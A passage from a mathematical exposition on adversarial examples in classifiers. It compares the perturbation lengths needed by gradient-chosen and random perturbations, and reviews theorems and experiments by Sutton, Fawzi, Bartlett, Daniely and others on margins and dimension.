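All three proofs use the fact that a cap of a high-dimensional ball has very little volume. A wrongly labelled point lies in the cap of its ball beyond the boundary, and a point with a margin above $\ell$ lies in a cap on the opposite side of the ball. The proof for noise uses a distance $t$ between 0 and $g$. A noisy point can end up on the wrong side only if it started closer than $t$ to the boundary or already beyond it, or if the noise moved it more than $t$ towards the boundary. Each event corresponds to a cap, and choosing $t = gr/(1+r)$ makes the two volume bounds equal.

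The uniform case shows what happens more directly. A single coordinate of a uniform point in a high-dimensional unit ball is nearly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. The margins therefore cluster around $g$ with a spread of $1/\sqrt{D}$. The noise component towards the boundary has standard deviation $r/\sqrt{D}$. Adding the variances gives

$$\Pr(\text{wrong label under noise}) \approx Q\!\left(\frac{g\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}\right).$$

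Sutton and colleagues ran simulations with $g = 0.05$ and noise radii of up to $r = 2.5$, fifty times the typical margin. For these values the approximation gives:

| $D$ | Spread of the margins | Wrong without noise | Wrong with noise, $r = 2.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.045 | 13% | 34% |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3% |
| 150,528 | 0.0026 | below $10^{-80}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |

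Theorem 6 gives a loose upper bound on the error rate here, 36% at $D = 10{,}000$ and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at $D = 150{,}528$. The table also shows that what counts as "high-dimensional" depends on the margin. At the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this length still causes many errors because $g\sqrt{D}$ is only 2.8.

The model keeps the radius of the balls, the distance $g$ and the noise radius $r$ fixed as $D$ grows, so it belongs in the first row of the scaling table. If the noise instead has a fixed strength $s$ per coordinate, then $r = s\sqrt{D}$, and the formula above tends to $Q(g/s)$ rather than zero.

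### Two half-balls with no gap

The first model cannot represent two classes that touch without overlapping, because at $g = 0$ the balls coincide and the classifier does no better than chance. Sutton and colleagues handle this case by cutting a unit ball in half, assigning one class to each half and moving the halves apart until each flat face lies at distance $g$ from the boundary. Points are distributed uniformly in the two halves. The classifier is always correct on clean data in this model, even at $g = 0$.

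A chosen perturbation of length $\ell$, between $g$ and $1+g$, flips a random point with probability at least $1 - (1 - (\ell-g)^2)^{D/2}$ (Theorem 18), so vulnerability is again typical. For random noise from a ball of radius $r > g$, the proof of Theorem 19 gives

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \le \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{g^2}{r^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

The theorem has $\tfrac14$ in place of $\tfrac12$, which is too small because the true probability approaches 0.35 for $g = 0$ and $r = 2$. When $g > 0$, the bound vanishes exponentially. When $g = 0$, the bound is $\tfrac12$ in every dimension, and the flip probability does not vanish either.

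When $r = 1$, the flip probability is exactly $\tfrac14$ in every dimension. The point and the noise vector have identically distributed components along the boundary's normal, so the noise component is larger in absolute value in half of all draws, and it points towards the boundary in half of those.

For other radii, multiply both components by $\sqrt{D}$. In high dimensions they become $z$ and $rz'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are independent standard normal variables. The prediction flips when $z$ and $z + rz'$ have opposite signs. The point $(z, z')$ lies in a uniformly random direction from the origin of the plane, and the lines $z = 0$ and $z + rz' = 0$ cross there at an angle of $\arctan r$. The signs differ in the two opposite wedges between these lines, so

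$$\lim_{D\to\infty}\Pr(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}.$$

This is 3% for $r = 0.1$ and 38% for $r = 2.5$. Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 20 gives only a lower bound for the limit. It is twice too large as stated, because of the factor 2 that their formula for caps omits. The corrected bound,

$$\sup_{0<p<1}\; p\;Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-p))}}{r}\right),$$

is about 0.06 for $r = 1$. It is far below the exact $\tfrac14$ but still positive, which is all that their conclusion requires.

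When $g = 0$, flips stay common because the margins shrink at the same rate as the noise component (third row of the scaling table). Most of the volume of a high-dimensional half-ball lies near its flat face, so the median margin is about $0.67/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.007 for $D = 10{,}000$. A positive gap adds a distance that does not shrink. The gap starts to matter when $g$ is comparable to $r/\sqrt{D}$, which happens at about $D = 400$ for $g = 0.05$ and $r = 1$. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss adversarial perturbations because of a gap between the classes.

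A random linear classifier produces shrinking margins without any half-balls. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider Gaussian inputs with variance $1/D$ per coordinate, so that a typical input has length 1. They count only "consistent" attacks, which flip the model's prediction but leave the score of the true classifier unchanged. Such an attack must be perpendicular to the true weight vector. If $m$ is the correlation between the true and the learned weights, an attack of length $\ell$ exists with probability close to

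$$1 - 2\,Q\!\left(\ell\sqrt{D(1-m^2)}\right).$$

For $m = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.05$, this is 17% at $D = 100$ and 97% at $D = 10{,}000$. It approaches 1 for every fixed $\ell$ unless the learned weights exactly match the true ones. Gaussian noise with a total length of $\sigma = 0.05$ flips the same model in $\arctan(0.05)/\pi = 1.6\%$ of draws in every dimension. As $D$ grows, chosen perturbations therefore become more effective in this model, while the effect of random ones stays the same.

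### Enlarging an image by copying pixels

Replacing each pixel of a picture with a $b \times b$ block of copies raises the dimension from $D$ to $b^2D$ without adding any information. The distance between any two pictures grows by a factor of $b$, and so does the length of noise with the same $s$ in every pixel. The new margin depends on how the classifier uses the copies.

Suppose the classifier averages each block and then applies the original classifier. Averaging turns a perturbation $R$ of the large picture into a perturbation $r$ of the small one. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $\|r\| \le \|R\|/b$, with equality if $R$ is constant within each block. The margin is therefore exactly $b\tau$. Averaging also reduces independent noise from $s$ to $s/b$ per pixel, so the large picture under noise of scale $s$ has the same flip probability as the small one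 under noise of scale $s/b$. This holds for boundaries of any shape.

A classifier that reads only the top left pixel of each block gives the same answers on all copied pictures, but its margin is still $\tau$, so enlarging the picture gives it no extra protection from noise. For a digit with 784 pixels, a flat boundary at distance 1 and $s = 0.5$, the alternatives compare as follows.

| | Original | Enlarged ($b = 4$), averaging | Enlarged ($b = 4$), one pixel per block |
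| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension | 784 | 12,544 | 12,544 |
| Noise length | 14 | 56 | 56 |
| Margin | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Flip probability | 2.3% | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | 2.3% |

Among linear classifiers that give the same scores on copied pictures, the one that spreads its weight evenly over each block has the shortest weight vector and hence the largest margin. Adding weights that sum to zero within each block leaves those scores unchanged, but can make the weight vector arbitrarily long and the margin arbitrarily small.

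If the experimenter draws noise for the small picture and copies it along with the pixels, the noise and the margin both grow by a factor of $b$ under averaging, so the flip probability does not change. The copied noise is constant within each block, so it is not isotropic in the large space.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) tested whether dimension itself causes adversarial examples by training linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200. The adversarial perturbations looked equally strong at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many dimensions. An equal change per pixel means the Euclidean margin grew about sevenfold, as it does for a classifier that averages its inputs.

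*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about this scaling that covers all classifiers. If every classifier of the original digits is wrong, or can be made wrong within distance $\ell$, on a certain share of the pictures, then the same is true of every classifier of the enlarged digits within distance $b\ell$, and vice versa. The first direction follows from restricting a large-picture classifier to copied pictures, and the converse follows from averaging. In experiments on enlarged MNIST, networks trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling. The paper also proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for sufficiently spread-out classes, and it concludes that the data distribution, rather than the dimension, is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

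### Margins of trained networks at different resolutions

Real high-resolution pictures contain detail that copied pixels lack, and an ordinary network may not learn to average pixels. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by interpolation and trained networks at each size. Robustness tended to fall as the input grew. It was also worse for very small inputs under all attacks but one.

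Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, shrinking high-resolution photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side so that the subject stayed the same. Their three datasets contained vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes (Food-30) and synthetic pictures labelled by the image generator that made them (ResynthDB). They trained four architectures on each dataset at each resolution, both without a defence and with each of three defences. They recorded the distortion at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified pictures.

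They measure distortion as the mean squared change per coordinate, and their finding that attacks get easier with resolution rests on this measure. Fooling the most robust network at 400 pixels took roughly 6 to 20 times less distortion than fooling the most robust one at 64 pixels, depending on the dataset. However, the length of the perturbation is $\sqrt{D \times \text{mean squared change}}$. From 64 to 400 pixels, $D$ rises from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39, so the length grows whenever the mean squared change falls by less than that factor. The table gives the lengths for some of the networks, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

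| Dataset and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food-30, ResNet50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

On Food-30, the length grew for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence when the resolution increased from 64 pixels to 400. On ResynthDB, it grew for all eight combinations with EfficientNet or CLIP (a pre-trained image encoder). It fell for seven of the eight with ResNet50 or MobileNet and barely changed for the eighth. For the most robust VegSeed network at each resolution, the length rose from 2.9 to 4.6, with a dip at 128 pixels.

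These lengths overstate the typical margin, because nine pictures in ten need no more than the stated length and a better attack might find shorter perturbations. They are still a useful guide to scaling. Across the 32 combinations on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the length changed by factors between 0.34 and 2.8 while $\sqrt{D}$ rose by a factor of 6.25. No network's margin grew as much as averaging copied pixels would give, or shrank as fast as $1/\sqrt{D}$.

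If the boundaries were flat and typical margins scaled like these lengths, noise of fixed total length would become less harmful as resolution increased for all 32 combinations. For noise of fixed strength per pixel, the effect of resolution would depend on the task and the network. ResNet50 would tolerate about twice as much noise per pixel at 400 pixels as at 64 on Food-30, but only about half as much on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that vulnerability may grow faster with resolution when classification relies on weak cues, as it may when a network has to tell image generators apart.

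## Why a chosen direction needs far less than a random one

Take a point at distance $\tau$ from a single flat boundary with unit normal $u$. An attacker who knows $u$ crosses the boundary with a step of length $\tau$. An experimenter who instead draws a random unit vector $v$ and moves along it, forwards or backwards, reaches the boundary after a distance

$$t = \frac{\tau}{|u\cdot v|} \approx \frac{\tau\sqrt{D}}{|z|},$$

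because in high dimensions $u \cdot v$ behaves like $z/\sqrt{D}$ with $z$ standard normal. Half of all random directions need more than $1.48\,\tau\sqrt{D}$, and 90% need between 0.51 and 16 times $\tau\sqrt{D}$. The average is infinite, since directions almost parallel to the boundary need enormous steps, so the median is the better summary.

For an ImageNet-size image, $\sqrt{D} = 388$ and the median random direction needs a step 575 times the margin. The root-mean-square change per pixel is $\tau/\sqrt{D}$ for the chosen step and $\tau/|z|$ for the random one. With $\tau = 1$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, the chosen step changes a typical pixel by 0.0026, while the median random step changes it by 1.48, which is more than the range from black to white.

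Fixing the length of Gaussian noise and counting flips gives the same scaling. By $Q(\tau\sqrt{D}/\sigma)$, the noise flips the prediction in 1% of draws at $\sigma = 0.43\,\tau\sqrt{D}$ and in 16% at $\sigma = \tau\sqrt{D}$. Repeating the draw helps only a little. For the ImageNet-size picture, even a rate of one flip in a million draws requires noise 82 times as long as the margin.

### How the gradient reveals the normal

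The attacker's advantage depends on finding $u$ among all the directions of a high-dimensional space, which takes little computation. Let $g(x) = f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ be the predicted class's score minus a rival's. For linear scores, the gradient $\nabla g$ is $w_y - w_k$ at every point, so the normal towards the boundary is $-\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|$ and the distance to the boundary is $g(x)/\|\nabla g\|$. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes all $D$ components of $\nabla g$ together, with only as much computation as a few evaluations of the network.

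An attacker who can read the scores but not the weights can find a direction that closes the gap between the scores by changing one coordinate at a time and measuring how the gap changes. For linear scores this takes $D + 1$ evaluations, or 150,529 for an ImageNet-size image. This number grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number of random draws needed to find a flip at a fixed multiple of the margin grows exponentially.

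Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at $x$ may not point at the nearest part of the boundary. What matters is how much the gradient changes on the way there. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that the error of the linear approximation after a step $r$ is at most $\|r\|$ times the largest change of the gradient within distance $\|r\|$ of $x$. If that change is at most a fraction $\eta$ of $\|\nabla g(x)\|$ over the relevant distance, then

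$$\frac{g(x)}{(1+\eta)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|} \;\le\; \tau_k \;\le\; \frac{g(x)}{(1-\eta)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

The left inequality holds because no path can close the gap at a rate above $(1+\eta)\|\nabla g(x)\|$. The right one holds because a straight step against the gradient closes it at a rate of at least $(1-\eta)\|\nabla g(x)\|$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a single gradient therefore gives the distance to within about 10%.

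Many attacks follow the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of a score gap. With two classes the loss depends on the input only through the gap, so both gradients lie along the same line. With more classes the loss gradient mixes the rivals. For linear scores and the cross-entropy loss it is

$$\sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. In the running example all nine rivals are equally probable, and the loss gradient points between their nine boundaries. A step along it flips the prediction at length 0.85, although the margin is 0.63. DeepFool avoids this loss by estimating the distance to each rival's boundary separately and heading for the nearest.

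### Why margins are small compared with the input

The ratio $\sqrt{D}$ only relates the lengths of the two perturbations, so it does not explain why the shorter one is also short compared with the image. One reason comes from analyzing a classifier with random weights, which again involves projecting a vector onto a random direction.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of $w \cdot x$, and $w$ points in a uniformly random direction. The margin of a fixed input $x$ is

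$$\tau = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{\|x\|\,|z|}{\sqrt{D}} .$$

Most of $x$ lies parallel to the boundary, and its perpendicular component has a length of only about $\|x\|/\sqrt{D}$. For an image, $\|x\|/\sqrt{D}$ is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5, the margin has a median of 0.34 and a mean of 0.40 at every resolution, while $\|x\|$ grows with $\sqrt{D}$.

In this model, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is about $\|x\|\,|z|/|z'|$, where $z'$ is a second, nearly independent normal variable. The median of $|z|/|z'|$ is 1, so half of all random directions require a step longer than the picture vector to cross the boundary. The step in the chosen direction is shorter by a factor of order $\sqrt{D}$.

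In 2021 Bartlett and colleagues extended this result to networks with several ReLU layers, independent Gaussian weights and no offsets. They consider a single output $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class. For any fixed nonzero input, with probability at least $1-p$, one step along a multiple of the gradient changes the sign, and its length is at most

$$c\,\|x\|\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{D}} .$$

The constant $c$ depends on the network's depth and may grow exponentially with it. The theorem also requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest, so no layer can be exponentially narrower than another.

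The factor $1/\sqrt{D}$ has the same origin as in the linear case. A ReLU network without offsets is homogeneous: doubling the input doubles the output. It follows that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$, and the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} = \left|\,x \cdot \frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\,\right| .$$

The gradient depends on $x$, because the input determines which ReLU units are active. But Bartlett and colleagues show that, because the weights are symmetrically distributed, the gradient at $x$ has the same distribution as if independent coin tosses had determined which units were active. Its direction is therefore uniformly random, and the estimate has exactly the same distribution as the linear margin.

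The harder part of the proof shows that the estimate is accurate. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In a wide network, a small step switches few units, and together they change the gradient only slightly. But depth has to be limited, because when the number of layers grows like a power of $D$, the random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

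Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. Let the input consist of $n$ positions with $q$ numbers each, so $D = nq$. If the first layer has random weights with no preferred direction and all activation functions are odd, then with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2/32}$ an input with a nonzero output has a sign-changing neighbour at relative distance

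$$\frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \frac{t}{\sqrt{q-2}}\,\rho .$$

The factor $\rho$ measures how similar the vectors at different positions are. It equals 1 when they are all multiples of one vector and falls to about $1/\sqrt{\min(q,n)}$ for random inputs. So the relative distance is of order $1/\sqrt{D}$ for random inputs with $n \le q$, and of order $1/\sqrt{q}$ in the worst case. A second theorem gives the same distance for ReLU networks of constant depth, but with a weaker probability bound.

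Daniely's proof uses rotations rather than gradients. Rotating the vectors at all positions together leaves the distribution of the random network unchanged, so it is enough to consider a fixed network on a randomly rotated input. With odd activations, the output is positive for at most half of all rotations and negative for at most half. By concentration of measure, nearly every rotation is then close to one that gives the output the opposite sign. This proves that an adversarial example exists but doesn't show how to find it, whereas Bartlett and colleagues' theorem gives the step that reaches one. Daniely's proof also needs many numbers per position. For an ordinary colour picture, which has three values per pixel, its bound on the perturbation's length exceeds the length of the input and so guarantees nothing.

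Both theorems concern untrained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. Successful attacks on trained networks are still roughly as long as one would expect with random weights. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked the training pictures. The average length of a successful attack was between 0.40 and 1.50, depending on the pair. A random linear classifier would have an average margin of 0.40 on pictures with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. The attack lengths are upper bounds on the margins and leave out pictures on which the attack failed, so the figures agree only in order of magnitude, and this agreement doesn't show that the cause is the same. But training did not push the boundaries to distances comparable with the length of the pictures themselves,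 which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 picture with that pixel value.

### Searching inside a random subspace

The semi-random perturbations of Fawzi and colleagues, confined to a random subspace of dimension $m$, connect the two extremes. Let $P$ be the projection onto this subspace. For a step $r$ inside it, $u \cdot r = Pu \cdot r$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\|Pu\|\,\|r\|$. To cross the flat boundary, $u\cdot r$ must reach $\tau$. The shortest step therefore points along $Pu$ and has length

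$$\|r_m\| = \frac{\tau}{\|Pu\|} \approx \tau\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}},$$

since the subspace contains a share of about $m/D$ of the squared length of $u$.

Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues makes this precise for a linear classifier with $C$ classes. With probability at least $1 - 2(C+1)p$,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\;\tau \;\le\; \|r_m\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\;\tau,$$

where $\zeta_1 = 1/\beta_2$ and $\zeta_2 = 1/\beta_1$ are the reciprocals of the factors that bound the projected share, with $m$ in place of $K$. They do not depend on $D$. The number of classes enters through the lower bound: a single rival within reach makes the perturbation short, so all rivals must be far away inside the subspace to make it long. For the upper bound it is enough to consider the nearest rival.

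With $p = 0.05$, the perturbation's length lies between 0.90 and 1.13 times $\tau\sqrt{D/m}$ for $m = 250$, but between 0.31 and 33 times that value for $m = 1$. With ten classes, though, the stated probability is negative at $p = 0.05$, so $p$ must be smaller. For 1,000 classes, an ImageNet-size picture and $m = 1{,}505$ (1% of the dimensions), setting $p = 0.00005$ gives a 90% probability that the perturbation is between 9.2 and 10.9 times as long as the margin.

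An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions thus needs only about ten times the adversarial length, and a perturbation of that length can still be hard to see. Gaussian noise with a typical length of $10\tau$ crosses a flat boundary in this space about once in $10^{329}$ draws, whereas the attacker can find the crossing with 1,506 score evaluations if the scores are linear.

Restricting the noise to the subspace would not make it more effective. Noise of total length $\sigma$ spread over $m$ dimensions has a larger standard deviation per coordinate, $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, but the part of the normal inside the subspace has a length of only $\sqrt{m/D}$. The noise's standard deviation along the normal is the product of the two, $\sigma/\sqrt{D}$, as before. A smaller subspace reduces the attacker's advantage over the noise only because the attacker has fewer directions to choose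 from.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four trained networks: LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For 1,000 random samples per network, they used a method similar to DeepFool to search for the shortest flipping perturbation in the whole space and in a random subspace. They averaged the ratio of the subspace length to the whole-space length and multiplied it by $\sqrt{m/D}$. The result is 1 if the square-root law is exact. The table gives means and standard deviations.

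| Network | $m/D = 1/4$ | $1/16$ | $1/36$ | $1/64$ | $1/100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

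The law holds to within 10% throughout. Even a perfectly flat boundary would produce some deviation, because the average of $1/\|Pu\|$ is slightly larger than $\sqrt{D/m}$. For MNIST, 1% of the dimensions is eight, and a single flat boundary would give a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with measured values of 1.05 and 0.34. The lower mean is plausible with ten classes, since another class may be easier to reach inside the subspace. For ImageNet, 1% is 1,505 dimensions, and a flat boundary would give a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The measured mean is 4% higher and the standard deviation is three to four times larger, so either these boundaries are not exactly flat or the search is less efficient inside a subspace.

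The table supports the ratio more firmly than the lengths, because if the search overestimates both perturbations by the same factor, that factor cancels. The table doesn't test purely random directions, since its smallest subspaces contain 1% of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate smaller subspaces with one picture of a cauliflower. VGG-F classifies it as an artichoke after an adversarial perturbation, a semi-random one with $m = 10$, or a random one, and only the random one is clearly visible. For $m = 10$, the law predicts that the semi-random perturbation is 123 times as long as the adversarial one.

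Another demonstration used a structured subspace built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Here $D/m = 228$, for which the law would predict a perturbation about 15 times the adversarial length. An invisible combination of these words changed the network's prediction to "pineapple". Theorem 1 doesn't apply to such a subspace, but the example suggests that a structured subspace can behave much like a random one if it isn't nearly perpendicular to the adversarial direction.

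For nonlinear networks, the law also requires boundaries with small curvature, as Fawzi and colleagues state in a second theorem. Their networks date from 2014 or earlier. A more recent check covers only the projection behind the law but includes models from 2025. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied ten language models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-14B. A language model's hidden state is the list of numbers it passes from one layer to the next. Bell took the state halfway through each model and selected the 128 directions in which the gradient of the loss varied most. He then compared the distance between neighbouring prompts' states before and after projecting the states onto these directions.

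If differences between prompts pointed in random directions, the projection would keep a fraction $\sqrt{128/D}$ of the distance, which is 0.41 for GPT-2 Small ($D = 768$). Across the ten models, the measured fractions followed this square-root law with a slope of 0.93 and an $R^2$ of 0.93. The agreement is surprising, because the 128 directions were not random and the differences between prompts were far from isotropic. Bell therefore treats the law as an empirical regularity rather than a consequence of the theorem for isotropic vectors. The experiment measured only distances between hidden states, so it does not show how much noise it takes to change GPT-2 Small's predictions.

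### Two thousand random perturbations per image

Sutton and colleagues compared chosen and random perturbations on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing) and six classes from the German traffic sign benchmark GTSRB. For each pair of classes, they trained a small convolutional network to tell the two apart. For each picture the network classified correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 equally spaced step lengths between 0 and 5 along it. The attack length $\ell$ is the length of the shortest step that flipped the prediction.

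For every picture with a successful attack, the experiment used random perturbations drawn uniformly from balls of radius $\ell$, $2\ell$, $5\ell$ and $10\ell$. The same 2,000 random vectors served for all pictures and were rescaled each time. A picture counted as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed its class.

They repeated the experiment on 20,480 ImageNet validation images with two pretrained 1,000-class networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, this time counting any change of label as a flip. They report detailed results only for the radius $10\ell$ because smaller radii produced virtually no flips.

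The table gives percentages for test images, or validation images for ImageNet. For the first three datasets, the percentages are medians over pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

| Dataset | Attack succeeded | Flipped at $2\ell$ | Flipped at $5\ell$ | Flipped at $10\ell$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
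| GTSRB | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07 | – | – | 1.4 |

The flip percentages cover only the pictures on which the attack succeeded. Training pictures gave similar values, with a median of 41.19% for CIFAR-10 at $10\ell$. Across all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, the percentage for training pictures ranged widely, from 4% for deer and horses to 56% for dogs and trucks.

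A picture counted as flipped if even one of 2,000 random perturbations changed the network's prediction. Even then, most perturbations usually left it unchanged. Sutton and colleagues show two such pictures from the task of telling cats from aeroplanes. At $10\ell$, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations flipped the cat and four flipped the aeroplane. The experiment confirms that a random perturbation must be several times longer than a chosen one to have a noticeable effect, but it also shows far more flips than a flat boundary at distance $\ell$ would allow.

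### Why so many pictures flipped

For noise from a ball of radius $10\tau$, the flat-boundary bound is $\tfrac12(1 - 0.01)^{D/2}$, which is $10^{-7}$ per draw for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. If the attack length $\ell$ were the margin, at most 0.02% of the vulnerable pictures should flip at least once in 2,000 draws, but about 41% did.

| Dataset | $D$ | Bound for one draw | Bound for 2,000 draws | Observed | $\ell/\tau$ for an even chance of a flip |
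| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | $10^{-7}$ | 0.02% | 41% | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.13% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,352 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.7% | 57% | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | $10^{-329}$ | $10^{-326}$ | 1.4–2.5% | 11 |

Fashion-MNIST images have 784 pixels, but Sutton and colleagues fed each one to the network as three identical colour channels. For one class pair, the sum of an attack's absolute pixel changes averaged 27 times its Euclidean length. With 784 coordinates, this ratio can be at most 28, and only if every coordinate changes by the same amount, so the perturbations probably had 2,352 coordinates, one per pixel in each channel. If only 784 coordinates were independent, a flat boundary at distance $\ell$ would imply flips for 99% of the images, more than were observed.

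The simplest explanation for the excess is that the attacks were not the shortest possible. The last column of the table shows how much too long they would have to be. A picture has an even chance of at least one flip in 2,000 draws when each draw flips it with probability $0.00035$. At a flat boundary, this corresponds to a margin of 3.39 standard deviations of the noise component perpendicular to the boundary. For CIFAR-10 and a radius of $10\ell$, that standard deviation is $10\ell/\sqrt{3072} = 0.18\,\ell$, so the margin would be $0.61\,\ell$ and the attack 1.6 times the shortest possible length. The chance of at least one flip in 2,000 draws rises fairly steeply with this ratio, from 7% at 1.4 to above 99% at 2.

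The same reasoning applies to the other radii. On CIFAR-10, noise at $5\ell$ has an even chance of flipping the prediction only if the attack is 3.3 times too long, and noise at $2\ell$ only if it is 8.2 times too long. The observed percentages would therefore fit a distribution in which roughly 41% of attacks were more than 1.6 times too long, 2.6% more than 3.3 times and 0.2% more than eight times. This is plausible for a method that computes one gradient and never corrects its direction.

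Two individual pictures allow a rougher check. The attack on the cat picture had length 1.94, and 4.15% of random perturbations of length 19.4 flipped the prediction. A flat boundary would produce this flip rate at a distance of 0.61, so the attack was 3.2 times as long as a flat boundary would require. For the aeroplane, with an attack length of 0.39 and a flip rate of 0.2%, the attack was 1.9 times as long as a flat boundary would require.

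Some attacks were certainly longer than the margin. If the attack length $\ell$ equaled the margin, perturbations from a ball of radius $\ell$ would never flip a picture, but for one GTSRB pair they flipped 1.8% of the vulnerable test pictures. Part of the reason may be that the tested step lengths were 0.02 apart. A picture at distance 0.001 from the boundary gets an attack length of 0.02, twenty times its margin, even if the attack direction is perfect. The average attack length for that GTSRB pair was only 0.24, so pictures very close to the boundary were probably common. Such pictures could also account for some of the ImageNet flips, which require an attack length of about 11 times the margin.

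For most pictures the spacing is too fine to matter, so the direction must have been wrong. With two classes and a linear score gap, the loss gradient would point along the normal, so a wrong direction implies that the gradient changed between the picture and the boundary. The attack's failures also suggest this. On Fashion-MNIST, it found no flip up to length 5 for almost half of the pictures, although successful attacks had average lengths between 1.8 and 3.1.

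The competing explanation is that the boundary is curved. If it bends towards the picture in many directions, random noise can reach it more often than the margin suggests, even when $\ell$ is correct. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements are evidence against a strong effect of this kind. Their perturbations within a random 1% of the dimensions were about ten times as long as the adversarial ones, the same multiple as Sutton and colleagues' largest noise. Such curvature would have made them shorter than the square-root law predicts, but on CIFAR-10 they were 10% longer. This evidence is indirect because the two studies used different networks and Fawzi and colleagues used an iterative attack.

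Running an iterative attack on Sutton and colleagues' networks would show how much of the excess comes from poor attacks. Another test is to vary the noise length for a single picture. If the cat's boundary is flat and 0.61 away, halving the noise should lower the flip rate from 4.15% to about 0.025%. If the boundary is 1.94 away and curves towards the picture, the flips should almost disappear, because the effect of the curvature depends on the square of the sideways part of the noise, so halving the noise cuts that effect to a quarter.

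## Curved decision boundaries

Noise parallel to a flat boundary has no effect on the prediction, but if the boundary is curved, the same noise can move the point closer to it or farther away. In high dimensions almost all of the noise is of this kind, so concentration of measure, which keeps flips rare at a flat boundary, can make them almost certain at a curved one.

### A point inside a ball

Suppose the region of the predicted class is a ball of radius $R$, and $x$ lies at distance $\tau$ inside its surface. Let $u$ be the unit vector that points from the centre towards $x$. Since $x$ is at distance $R - \tau$ from the centre, the noisy point is at squared distance

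$$(R-\tau)^2 + 2(R-\tau)\,u\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2 .$$

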